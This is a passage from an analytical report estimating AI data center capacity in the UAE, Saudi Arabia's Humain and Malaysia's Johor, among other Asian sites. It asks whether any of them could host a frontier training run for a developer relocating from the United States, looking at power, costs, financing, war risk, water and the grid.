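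Whether frontier training could move to the UAE depends mostly on how much of the campus stays in one place. Two people told Reuters that the first phase would go ahead at the existing site with some added protection, and that the rest would probably be spread out. Reuters uses "first phase" for the whole 1 GW of Stargate UAE, but others use it for the first 200 MW. If the full 1 GW stays together, the UAE could still have a frontier-scale site in early 2028. If only the first 200 MW stays, the site would have about a fifth of the power that a frontier training run needs by then.

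OpenAI's plans are also uncertain. It told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE, but Fattah and colleagues write that it has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad and that the first phase of the campus reportedly no longer uses the Stargate name. The name change may mean little, since OpenAI has also dropped the name from other new projects.

### Could a dispersed campus host one training run?

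Splitting the campus into several sites would make it harder for Iran to destroy but would make a single large training run more difficult, because the sites would have to exchange results after every step.

The time needed to move the data depends mainly on how much there is, because distance adds little delay. Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah are each roughly 200 km (125 miles) from the site near Al Dhafra, and light crosses that distance through a fiber-optic cable in about a thousandth of a second.

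Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 trillion parameters at two sites, and each site works on half the data. After each step, the sites have to combine their adjustments to the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, each site sends 20 terabytes, or 160 terabits, to the other. This would take 1.6 seconds over cables that carry 100 terabits per second in each direction, and 16 seconds over cables with a tenth of that capacity. If the computation for each step takes 20 seconds, the slower cables would make the run 80% longer, unless the software can send some of the data while the chips are still working.

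The UAE could probably solve this with enough fiber, since the state has close ties to the builder and controls the territory between the sites. The distances are only a few times greater than those between the parts of Google's training clusters. Planning may be harder, because someone would have to lay the cables and install matching chips before a developer needed them, and owners who expect to sell inference have little reason to do so.

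Without those links, the size of the largest single site would limit the size of a training run. If the UAE built the remaining capacity in 500 MW blocks, for example, each block would have as much power as a frontier run needs today, but only about a third of what one would need by mid-2028 in the middle case. The country could then have several gigawatts of AI data centers but no single site large enough for a frontier run.

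### How quickly can the UAE build now?

Before the war, the UAE's main advantage was speed. According to Just Security, connecting a 100 MW data center took an average of about 22 months there, compared with about two years in the United States. The figures come from a financial model that two of the article's authors helped build. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), describes the model in detail.

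The 22 months run from when a project has its permits and a source of power to when its first chips start working. They exclude the site search, permitting, and the additional year or so the data center is expected to need to reach its full 100 MW. A more complete count for the UAE would therefore be close to three years.

The 22-month average is also less solid than it sounds. According to a note in the source, it depends largely on Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE, which hadn't opened. Confidence in the source's estimates for countries other than the United States is moderate to low. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a report from an AI governance research center, noted that no data center of 100 MW or more had yet been built in the UAE. A two-month lead over the United States is well within the margin of error. The fastest American projects are also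 much quicker than the average. OpenAI had the first 147 MW of its Abilene site in Texas running after 13 months.

The Carnegie paper uses these times to estimate what a 100 MW data center would be worth in each of ten countries. It adds up the site's expected income and costs over twelve years, plus an estimate for the years after that, and gives less weight to money that arrives later. A site in the United States would be worth about $10 billion. Such a site brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so it loses about 5.5% of its value if it opens a year late, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled.

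Without the war, the same data center would be worth 3.5% more in the UAE than in the United States. The paper then tests two wartime cases.

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

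In the short war, the UAE's result falls by 5.2 percentage points, and delay is probably the largest cause. In the model, a six-month delay in the United States costs about $350 million, or 3.5% of the data center's value. The other two costs can be estimated from Epoch AI's figures for Stargate UAE, which imply capital spending of about $3.8 billion per 100 MW. Insurance at 0.5% of that would cost $19 million a year, or about $160 million over twelve years at the paper's 6% discount rate. If about 30% of the capital spending goes to things other than computing equipment, a 10% rise in their cost would add around $115 million. Together, these rough figures slightly exceed the model's total, but delay accounts for over half of them.

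The insurance assumption may be too low. The paper cites an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million for every $100 million of coverage after the fighting began. An owner who insured a whole data center at that price would pay ten times what the short-war case assumes. Prices that high might not last for twelve years, and owners could choose to insure only part of a site, but the cost would be large even for a year or two.

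Physical protection looks cheaper. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that security features such as perimeter walls could add 5–7% to the cost of a data center, or $1.5–2.1 billion on a $30 billion project. The estimate doesn't appear to include air defenses or construction inside mountains.

The UAE never had a clear cost advantage to offset these expenses. GovAI found that the total cost of a 100 MW data center was similar in the UAE and the United States, with cheaper construction in the UAE and cheaper energy in the United States. It suggested that American companies might be interested in the UAE because of subsidies, business opportunities or concern about delays at home.

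A 2% lower return would hardly deter a developer that had to leave the United States. But the economics affect how much capacity owners build before anyone needs it. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors remained committed, while some international investors preferred to wait.

The war also makes it less practical to start a new site in response to an order. Carnegie estimates that a UAE data center with permits and power in place needs 22 months to get its first chips running. A delay of six months to a year would raise that to between 28 and 34 months. A site that had permits and power at the end of 2026 would then have its first chips running between spring and autumn 2029, so a relocating developer would have to rely on buildings already under way.

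### Other capacity in the UAE

The Ajman data center is the nearest alternative to the campus. If it is as large as each of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi, it will have about 100 MW, or a fifth of what a frontier training run needs at the end of 2026.

In November 2025 Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 MW at Khazna data centers in the UAE, with the first part due before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether any of this was running by December. Some of it could be in the same buildings as other projects, so adding it to their totals might count the same capacity twice. G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and several chip companies in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

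Amazon's UAE data centers are unlikely to help. They provide general cloud services, and the war has put some of them out of action.

The table below covers only the 5 GW project. The projections for 2027 and 2028 combine Epoch AI's estimate with a possible delay of up to a year because of the war. They also assume that the UAE keeps to its plan for the full 1 GW of Stargate UAE.

| Date | Operating | Under construction | Announced only |
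|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | None | 0.2 GW | 4.8 GW |
| Start of December 2026 | None confirmed | At least 0.2 GW | Up to 4.8 GW |
| End of 2027 (projection) | 0.2–1 GW | Up to 0.8 GW | About 4 GW |
| End of 2028 (projection) | About 1 GW | Unknown | Up to 4 GW |
| 2030 | At least 1 GW if the plan holds | Unknown | Up to 4 GW, with no firm schedule |

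## How much computing power can Saudi Arabia's Humain deliver by 2030?

Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, plans to have 3 GW of AI data centers by 2030. It will more likely have between 0.5 and 1.5 GW, spread over several sites. Saudi Arabia could then host experiments and smaller training runs, but probably not a frontier run.

### Owners and targets

Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). The company builds data centers, rents out computing through Humain Cloud and develops ALLaM, an Arabic language model. PIF now owns 51% and the state oil company Aramco owns 49%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with some of its AI and digital assets. It also expects to use Humain's data centers in its industrial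 operations.

Humain first aimed for 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034. It has since raised the 2030 target to 3 GW, and EnterpriseAM puts the longer-term target at 6 GW. To reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, Humain would have to add about 0.7 GW a year for four years. Each year's addition would nearly equal the current capacity of OpenAI's whole Abilene site in Texas.

### What Humain has built and contracted

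Humain's current operating capacity is unclear. It expected its first Blackwell chips in December 2025, and its plans with Nvidia began with an 18,000-chip supercomputer, which would need roughly 50 MW. Even if Humain had installed every chip the US approved for it in November 2025, those chips would need only about 100 MW.

The largest site Humain has started is the campus at Oxagon, part of the state development Neom. In February 2025, DataVolt and Neom agreed to have a 1.5 GW first phase running there by 2028, according to MEED. Humain and DataVolt now expect only 100 MW in 2028, 93% less than agreed, as the first part of a 360 MW phase.

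Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a slightly earlier date, with the site opening in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both dates could be right if the first halls open in late 2027 and the rest of the 100 MW follows in 2028. A late 2027 opening would come 13 to 16 months after Humain announced the start of construction, about as long as the first part of Abilene took. Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026) reported that DataVolt is trying to build faster.

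The 84 MW expansion with Nvidia should arrive sooner. Humain plans to start installing the 14 MW of Blackwell chips before the end of 2026. Another 50 MW of Vera Rubin chips would go to a US customer in June 2027, and 20 MW to Humain Cloud a month or two later, according to EconoTimes. Both Vera Rubin projects still depend on final agreements.

The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) doesn't name the US customer. If the customer is a frontier developer, it would have a small amount of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia before any order to stop. The 50 MW would hold about 15,000 chips and supply about 7% of the power a frontier run needs in mid-2027 in the middle case.

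Humain is also building in and around Riyadh. In October 2026 it invited bids for a 100 MW data center at Al-Saad in the city, with an option to expand it to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion. Humain has expanded another contract, with the Saudi technology firm Al Moammar Information Systems, from 50 MW to 250 MW. That contract is worth more than $2.3 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a commentary on Humain's finances.

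Humain's other large projects are less advanced or harder to check:

- In November 2025 Humain and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, announced a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia. Its current state is unclear. If they built it on one site, it would have about as much power as a frontier run needs today.
- A joint venture with the chipmaker AMD and the network company Cisco aims for up to 1 GW by 2030. The partners were still expanding their plans in August 2026, as Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported.
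- Humain and the telecom company stc plan a joint venture to build up to 1 GW. Humain will own 51% of it, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure*.
- Humain has a 250 MW agreement with Together AI, an American company that rents out AI computing.
- AirTrunk, a data center developer, has signed an initial agreement for a $3 billion campus.

Amazon's main Saudi project is a cloud region, a group of data centers for general cloud services. Amazon has budgeted $5.3 billion for the region's three separate zones and plans to open it in December 2026, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). Like Amazon's sites in the UAE, it would be a poor place for a large training run. Amazon and Humain have also planned a separate zone of AI chips in Riyadh, but their progress is unclear.

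Adding these figures together would overstate the total. Oxagon and the projects with xAI, AMD and stc alone come to 4 GW, a third more than Humain's target for 2030. Some announcements probably describe the same capacity. For instance, the chips AMD supplies may go into a building already counted in another project's total. Humain hasn't said whether the 84 MW from Nvidia counts toward the 500 MW of Nvidia systems it planned in May 2025, or toward the 600,000 Nvidia chips it later planned for Saudi Arabia and the United States combined.

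### What the November 2026 loans pay for

On November 8, 2026, Humain signed two loan agreements with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra. Together they are worth up to $667 million. CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) gives the split:

| | Chip loan | Grid loan |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | $293 million | $373 million |
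| Pays for | Buying and installing AI chips | Substations, power lines and grid connections |
| Capacity supported (IT power) | About 25 MW | Up to 1 GW |

The grid loan supports forty times as much capacity as the chip loan but is only about a quarter larger, because grid equipment is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. At Stargate UAE's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, the grid loan would cover about 1% of a 1 GW data center. If 70% of the spending goes to computing equipment, the chips and servers for 1 GW would cost about $27 billion, ten times the cash that Aramco is putting in this year.

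The same figures suggest that chips and servers for the full 25 MW would cost about $670 million, more than twice the chip loan, so Humain would have to cover the rest from its own cash or other lenders. That 25 MW of IT power is enough for roughly 8,000 to 12,000 current chips and is about 5% of the power a frontier training run needs now.

Paying for the grid first makes sense because power lines and substations take a long time to build, and chips bought before there is power to run them quickly lose value in storage as newer generations come out. Nexithon Technologies points out that many developers finance the chips first, then find that the wait for a grid connection is longer than the wait for servers.

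Once a site has power and a finished building, developers can install chips within months, as happened at Colossus 1. Humain announced the Nvidia expansion in October 2026 and hopes to have the 50 MW for its US customer running eight months later.

A grid connection without a building saves much less time. Carnegie's 22-month figure for the UAE is for a site that already has permits and power, and Saudi construction is unlikely to be much faster. A developer starting on bare ground at a Saudi site with a new substation would still wait a year or more. The grid loan will shorten the relocation window considerably only if Humain also puts up buildings before it has tenants.

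The 1 GW may also be too spread out for a frontier training run. The loan covers connections for Humain's data centers in general, and the company says it holds more than 200 plots where it could build.

The loans also show how much an announced plan can shrink by the time contracts are signed. In January 2026, Infra and Humain published non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion to support 250 MW of data centers with chips for training and inference, according to SpaceDaily. The November loans total 56% of that money but help pay for chips for only 10% of the capacity. If Infra lent the remaining $533 million entirely for chips on the same terms, the money would support about 45 MW more, for a total of 70 MW.

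### Doubts about customers and money

Outsiders can't check much of Humain's plan because the company publishes few details. Its announcement of the Nvidia expansion gave no contract value, customer names, financing terms or precise opening dates. Humain and Infra haven't disclosed the interest rate on the November loans, the repayment period or how much Humain has borrowed so far.

Demand is also uncertain. Nexithon Technologies calls the preliminary Nebius agreement the first real sign of demand, but Nebius would take less than 2% of Humain's 2030 capacity target. Together AI's 250 MW would be a much larger commitment if the company signs a firm contract.

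Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in January 2026 that "demand growth for advanced compute is intensifying" (Oladimeji, 2026, *Humain and Infra Set up $1.2bn Financing Package*). He said this a month before the war with Iran began, so it doesn't show whether foreign customers still want to put their work in the Gulf. In October he told The National that Humain was "moving quickly" to bring in Nvidia's next chips "at meaningful scale." The US customer's 50 MW would support his view of demand if the final agreement goes through.

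Weak demand would leave more room for a relocating developer in Humain's existing buildings, but it would also give Humain less reason to finish the others. Infra's lending rules strengthen this effect, because it finances a data center only after tenants have signed for at least half of the capacity or are in advanced negotiations for it. A site that Infra finances should therefore open with about half of its space taken or close to being taken, and Humain may struggle to finance large empty buildings.

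Much of the expected demand is for using AI rather than training frontier models. Aramco wants AI for its oil business, and Humain Cloud serves companies and software developers. The 14 MW of Blackwell chips will come in servers of eight chips each instead of the tightly connected racks of 72 that suit the largest models. Humain also plans to train models, including its own, but a model like ALLaM needs far less computing than a frontier run. If Humain builds mainly for these customers, it has little reason to pay for the fast network that would let a whole site work on one training run.

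The money so far comes mostly from the Saudi state. PIF and Aramco own Humain, and Infra is a government fund, so the November loans are evidence of the government's commitment but little evidence of outside investors' confidence. EnterpriseAM saw the January agreement with Infra as a shift from signing preliminary deals with foreign companies to raising money at home. Humain also wants outside money. It has agreed with Infra to explore a fund that would bring in institutional investors, and it reportedly hired Goldman Sachs in 2026 to help finance 2 GW of data centers and chips.

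Humain will need more financing to build 3 GW of data centers. The Al-Saad tender and the Al Moammar contract imply that a building costs about $1 billion per 100 MW without chips, so 3 GW of buildings would cost around $30 billion. Chips and servers would add about $80 billion. Aramco's cash and the Infra loans total $3.3 billion, or 11% of the cost of the buildings alone. Tenants such as xAI or Amazon might bring their own chips, which would spare Humain the larger expense. But lenders that finance Gulf projects during a war will probably want higher returns, and an Iranian strike on a Saudi data center could lead them to delay.

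### Estimates for Saudi Arabia and its neighbors

The projects with a builder, a tender or a construction site are the best guide to 2030. If Humain finishes only the first 100 MW at Oxagon, the 250 MW Al Moammar contract and the first 100 MW at Al-Saad, it will have 450 MW. If it also finishes the whole 360 MW phase at Oxagon and takes up the option at Al-Saad, it will have 810 MW. Reaching 1.5 GW would require about 700 MW more from the projects with xAI, AMD and stc. The first two totals would be 100–200 MW too high if Al-Saad is part of the Al Moammar contract.

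Humain could exceed this range, since four years is long enough to plan and build a large site from scratch. SpaceX and OpenAI have built faster than the 0.7 GW a year that Humain needs. But they already had customers and chips lined up, and Humain has fallen far behind its original schedule for Oxagon.

Even 3 GW of capacity might not include a single site large enough for a frontier training run. If all 1.5 GW planned at Oxagon were running by mid-2030, the site would still have less than the 2.1 GW that such a run needs in the low case. Its 360 MW phase alone would supply 17% of that. A developer could still make good use of a few hundred megawatts there if its rivals had also stopped training.

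Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain add little to the Gulf's total so far. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, $20 billion would pay for about 530 MW if the venture spent it all in Qatar. Microsoft has planned a cloud region in Kuwait since 2025, but there is no firm figure for its capacity. Bahrain's best-known data centers are the Amazon cloud sites that Iran attacked.

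The table below covers only Humain and its partners and compares their capacity with the 3 GW target. The operating figures for 2026 and earlier are rough guesses, because Humain doesn't publish them.

| Date | Operating | Under construction | Announced only |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Under 0.05 GW | Unknown | Nearly 3 GW |
| Start of December 2026 | Under 0.1 GW | At least 0.1 GW | Up to 2.9 GW |
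| End of 2027 (projection) | 0.1–0.2 GW | 0.2–0.6 GW | At least 2.2 GW |
| End of 2028 (projection) | 0.2–0.5 GW | Unknown | Up to 2.8 GW |
| End of 2030 (projection) | 0.5–1.5 GW | Unknown | Up to 2.5 GW |

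## How much can Johor and the rest of Asia provide?

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 1.1 GW of data centers running in mid-2026, far more than the new AI campuses in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Most of its sites are too small for a frontier training run. The exception is a campus at Nusajaya that may already have nearly enough chips for one, though frontier runs will probably outgrow it during 2027.

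### Why data centers gathered in Johor

Singapore, Southeast Asia's digital hub, stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when data centers were using 7% of its electricity, according to Fortune (2025). The moratorium lasted until 2022, and Singapore has since approved only projects that meet its sustainability requirements. Developers went to Johor instead, where land was cheap and Singapore's undersea cables and engineers were close by.

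Industrial electricity was also much cheaper in Malaysia, at 6–9 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025 compared with 21–24 cents in Singapore, according to *Southeast Asia is planning four times the data centre capacity it runs* (Stan, 2026). At the midpoints of those prices, a data center that draws a steady 100 MW would save about $130 million a year by operating in Malaysia instead of Singapore.

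Politics helped too. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from AMRO, a research body that monitors East Asian economies, says both American and Chinese investors see Malaysia as neutral ground. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba have invested in Johor, and Chinese developers already train models in Southeast Asia.

Johor's operating data center capacity grew from 94 MW in 2023 to 1,110 MW in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield reported in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026).

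### Many sites and many owners

The Gulf's plans depend on a few state-backed companies and very large campuses. Johor's data centers belong to many firms, including DayOne of Singapore, YTL Power of Malaysia, NTT of Japan and ZDATA of China. State officials counted 19 operating centers in November 2026, which works out to an average of about 58 MW each. AMRO says more than half of Johor's data centers exceed 100 MW, but its table lists 12 operating centers totaling 397 MW in 2024, so at most three could have been that large.

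Much of the space serves ordinary cloud and internet companies. Tenants leased 260 MW in Johor in the first half of 2025, with social media accounting for 61% and demand for AI making up the rest, according to W.Media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*. At YTL's campus in Kulai, only 7.5 MW of the 298 MW under contract has AI equipment that YTL installed with Nvidia, according to Business Today's *Demand Fuels YTL Power's Ambitous Expansion To 600MW Data Centre Capacity* (2026). YTL leases out the other 290 MW as space, power and cooling. Tenants can install their own AI chips there, so 7.5 MW is the minimum AI capacity at the campus.

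Estimates of Johor's future data center capacity vary widely. The consultancy JLL puts the total at 7,000 MW, eight times the current level, once all projects planned and under construction are finished, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report. Cushman & Wakefield's total is 4,198 MW, including operating capacity. Knight Frank counts 8,542 MW still to come, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield includes a planned project only if an operator has committed to it and announced it, which may explain its lower figure.

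Builders had started on just 602 MW by mid-2026. Wood Mackenzie's *Southeast Asian data-centre power demand is set to explode*, a forecast to 2035, assumes that developers across the region will build half of their proposed projects. If half of Johor's proposed projects opened by 2030, the state would have about 2.7 GW by Cushman & Wakefield's count or 3.9 GW by JLL's. This is roughly consistent with AMRO's projection of 3–4 GW for all of Malaysia by 2029, since Johor had about 80% of the national total in 2024.

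### How large is the Nusajaya campus?

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the campus has 473 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 584,000 H100s. That is 97% of the 600,000 H100s that a frontier run needs at the end of 2026, so a 140-day run would take about 144 days there. If the estimate is right, Johor has a frontier-scale site today.

However, about half of that capacity is a projection. The first six buildings, with 240 MW, looked complete in January 2026. Four more were nearly finished in Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image, from March 27. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and another three for the site to reach full power, which gave an opening date of October 2. Without those four buildings, Nusajaya would have 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the same run would take about ten months.

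The chip count is less certain than the power. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips, but it estimates that the campus uses Nvidia H100s and newer B300s. Its figures imply H100s in the two oldest buildings and mostly B300s elsewhere, which would be a much better mix for training than Colossus 1's. If tenants filled some halls with ordinary servers, the count would be lower.

Several companies probably share the campus. DayOne had 15 customers in October 2026, and three hyperscalers each took about 200 MW or more across several of its markets, according to 睿思网's *DayOne将马来西亚融资额度提升至72亿美元，已计费容量突破1GW* (2026), a Chinese article based on the company's figures. A tenant that filled Nusajaya alone would be unusually large for DayOne. Epoch AI notes that the buildings in its data center entries may or may not share a network. A developer that wanted the whole site for one training run might have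 to displace several tenants and then connect the buildings.

Nusajaya probably holds most of Johor's advanced AI chips. Two rough methods give similar totals for the state:

- If AI's share of all operating space matched its 39% share of leasing in early 2025, AI would use about 430 MW.
- Nusajaya alone has 240–473 MW, depending on the last four buildings, and Epoch AI lists a second DayOne campus nearby, at Kempas.

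A reasonable range is 0.25–0.7 GW, with a best guess of 0.5 GW. That would put AI's share well above the world average, which was about 13% before 2026 according to figures in Knight Frank's *Data Centre Atlas 2026* (2026).

### Will Johor's sites keep up with frontier runs?

Epoch AI projects no growth at Nusajaya beyond 473 MW. DayOne could still expand in the area, since it bought another 65 acres there in 2026. Seven banks also doubled the financing for its Johor sites to 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) in October, according to *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026). But in the middle case, a frontier run needs 1.4 GW by mid-2028, about three times what Nusajaya has.

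YTL has the largest plans in Johor. Its Kulai campus had delivered 150 MW by March 2026, up from 110 MW a quarter earlier, and YTL wants to expand it to 1.2 GW, according to The Star's *YTL Power stamping its mark on DC sector* (2026). Even if YTL kept adding 40 MW every quarter, Kulai would have only about 510 MW by mid-2028.

In August 2026 YTL also announced a campus at Sedenak with JLand, a property company owned by the state's investment arm. W.Media's *YTL Power and JLand to partner* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate of 1.3–1.5 GW. So far the deal mainly covers land. YTL will buy about 145 acres, with an option on 400 more.

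Sedenak is in the same district as YTL's Kulai campus, so fast links between the two should be practical. Together they could reach 2.7 GW, enough for a frontier run in mid-2030 in the low case. This is probably Johor's best chance of hosting a frontier run then. YTL would have to build about 2.5 GW in four years, fill both campuses with similar chips and lease them to one customer. Kulai's contracted space is already split among four or five customers.

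### Electricity

Johor has enough power stations for now. Its plants can generate about 6.8 GW, and its demand is about 2.6 GW, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Johor's data centres could consume 40% electricity demand by 2035*. Data centers use about 24% of the state's electricity today, and Wood Mackenzie forecasts that they will use 40% of a larger total by 2035.

Getting that power to the data centers is harder. Across the state, power lines and substations run at about 30% of their capacity, but data centers have crowded into a few areas, especially Sedenak and Nusajaya. Wood Mackenzie reports a shortage of the 132-kilovolt substations that supply them. Some developers could avoid the shortage by connecting at 275 kilovolts and building a substation on their own land. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, is also building a 500-kilovolt substation at Sedenak.

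Many data center owners already have more power than they use. Tenaga has connected 36 data centers across Malaysia with a planned supply of about 4.5 GW, Bernama reported in July 2026. Their load in early 2026 was only 1.05 GW, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). Part of the gap exists because data centers rarely run at their maximum, but much of it is probably power for halls and servers that owners have yet to add.

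A developer could use one of these connections to open a new hall fairly quickly. Business Today cites analysts who say YTL's construction time has fallen from about 24 months to 12. Tenaga says a new grid connection now takes as little as 12 months instead of 36, according to The Star's *TNB's RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026). Both 12-month figures describe favorable cases and exclude the time needed to get chips. Even so, 12 months is much less than the 22 months a UAE site with permits and power needed before the war. Regulators are also starting to require operators to use a minimum share of the power they reserve, which should leave fewer connections idle.

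The grid would struggle with a much larger run. In the middle case, a frontier run in mid-2028 would draw 1.7–2.0 GW with cooling, or 65–75% of Johor's total demand today. By mid-2030 it would draw 7–8 GW. That is nearly as much as the Malaysian government expects all the country's data centers to use in 2035, which is 73,274 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 8.4 GW.

### Water, protests and renewable energy

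Officials have approved 21.277 million liters of treated water a day for the 19 operating data centers (Berita Harian, *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus*, 2026). This is 1.05% of Johor's average output of 2,034 million liters (Astro Awani, *Pusat data*, 2026). Companies originally asked for 73 million liters (Free Malaysia Today, *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres*, 2026).

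AMRO estimates that a water-cooled data center needs about 4.2 million liters of water a day per 100 MW. At that rate, a 500 MW site would need 21 million liters a day, as much as officials have approved for all 19 centers. Johor's existing centers use about 1.9 million liters of treated water a day per 100 MW, less than half of AMRO's estimate, because some use recycled water or designs that lose less water. Johor could physically supply a frontier-scale site, but a new one would probably have to use little drinking water to get approval.

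State policy already pushes developers that way. In late 2025 Johor banned two categories of data center that need up to 50 million liters of water a day, more than twice the total approved for all operating centers. Officials had turned down about 30% of the applications they received between June and October 2024, mostly because the operators hadn't shown that they would use resources sustainably.

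Local opposition can also slow construction. In February 2026, residents of southern Johor protested against a data center complex, in the first demonstrations of this kind in Malaysia, according to AsiaOne. JLL found that 57% of data center projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, and it lists local opposition among the causes, along with grid connections and equipment.

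State officials reject the claim that data centers are draining Johor's reservoirs. They have told operators that need more cooling water to get it from a separate supply, Johor Special Water. The chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, said in November that the state would not sacrifice residents' welfare to attract investment (Berita Harian, *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan*, 2026). A federal minister was more critical of the states, telling parliament that some projects win approval without anyone considering the available water (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026).

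Operators have responded by changing their designs. ZDATA says its Johor data center runs only on treated wastewater, and NTT says its own will recirculate cooling water in a closed loop. Bridge Data Centres says solar provides more than half of its power in the state.

New projects must now show where their electricity will come from, and approval increasingly depends on renewable energy. In June, DayOne (2026) announced contracts for about 1.5 GW of solar panels and 2.2 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Because panels produce little or nothing for much of the day, the Abu Dhabi project described earlier needs 5.2 GW of them to deliver a steady 1 GW. At that ratio, DayOne's panels would deliver a steady 290 MW or so. Its batteries could supply that much for less than eight hours, so Nusajaya will still need the grid at night.

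These limits mostly affect new buildings, because a developer that rented existing halls would use water and power that officials have already approved. AI projects also have an advantage over other newcomers. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that Malaysia had been limiting approvals for non-AI data centers over the previous one to two years while giving AI priority.

### Larger plans elsewhere in Asia

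Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026) forecasts how much data center capacity of all kinds will be running in each large city. It forecasts 1,152 MW for Johor in 2026. The table compares its forecasts for other Asian cities with some of the largest AI sites that companies have proposed in each country.

| Country | Running in main cities, 2026 | Large planned site | Owner | Target date |
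|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 931 MW (Mumbai, Chennai) | Jamnagar, up to 3 GW | Reliance Industries | No firm date |
| South Korea | 721 MW (Seoul) | South Jeolla, up to 3 GW | Stock Farm Road and partners | 2028 |
| Japan | 1,903 MW (Tokyo, Osaka) | Tomakomai, over 300 MW | SoftBank | First 50 MW in fiscal 2026 |
| Indonesia | 489 MW (Jakarta) | Kabil, Batam, 450 MW from the grid | DayOne | No firm date |
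| Thailand | 216 MW (Bangkok) | 859 MW under construction nationwide | Various | Various |

India's plans matter most to a relocating developer. Reliance, a conglomerate, said in 2025 that it had begun work on gigawatt-scale data centers at Jamnagar, on the west coast. At 3 GW, the site could host a frontier run until mid-2029 in the middle case and beyond 2030 in the low case. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. Google has more reason than most developers to finish its site, but would mainly use it for its own work.

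The South Korean figure is more doubtful. Stock Farm Road, an investment firm, announced the 3 GW project in early 2025, when Korea had nothing close to that size. The project would have more than four times the capacity of all the data centers now running in Seoul. SK Group and Amazon made a firmer commitment in 2025, but only for about 100 MW in Ulsan by 2029. SK has talked of expanding that site to 1 GW, but even that would be just short of what a frontier run would need at the end of 2028 in the low case.

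Japan has more capacity running than Johor, but its AI sites are small by frontier standards. The Noetra consortium's 140 MW site would have 28% of the power a frontier training run needs today. SoftBank's Tomakomai site in Hokkaido would also fall short, at 300 MW.

Indonesia's largest AI projects are on Batam, an island near Singapore. DayOne has secured about 450 MW of grid power for its Kabil campus, according to Converge Digest's *Singapore's DayOne accelerates growth with US$4.5 billion raise*. After cooling, that leaves roughly 320–375 MW for computing equipment. Firmus Technologies plans a 360 MW site on the island with Nvidia chips. If both sites opened in 2028 and were linked, they would have about half the power a frontier training run needs by mid-2028.

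Thailand had 859 MW of data center capacity under construction in mid-2026, more than Johor had. A single 500 MW site would make up well over half of that. Thailand may grow faster if Malaysia tightens its rules, and an analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that developers were already asking about larger campuses in southern Thailand.

Jakarta and Bangkok have more empty data center space than Johor. Knight Frank found that 20.5% of rentable capacity was vacant in Jakarta and 23.3% in Bangkok, compared with 0.7% in Johor. If those rates hold for all operating capacity, roughly 100 MW is vacant in Jakarta, 50 MW in Bangkok and 8 MW in Johor. A developer might use the space for experiments, but it is spread over many buildings, and halls designed for ordinary servers often lack the cooling and power that dense AI racks need.

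### Johor or another Asian site?

Through at least 2027, Johor is the more likely site for a single very large training run. Nusajaya is the only site in these countries that appears to already have nearly enough advanced chips, and the other candidates are either much smaller or years from opening. A developer that took over Nusajaya at the end of 2026 could start a frontier run there without building anything, if the current tenants left and the November 2026 US license rule for Malaysia and other countries allowed it.

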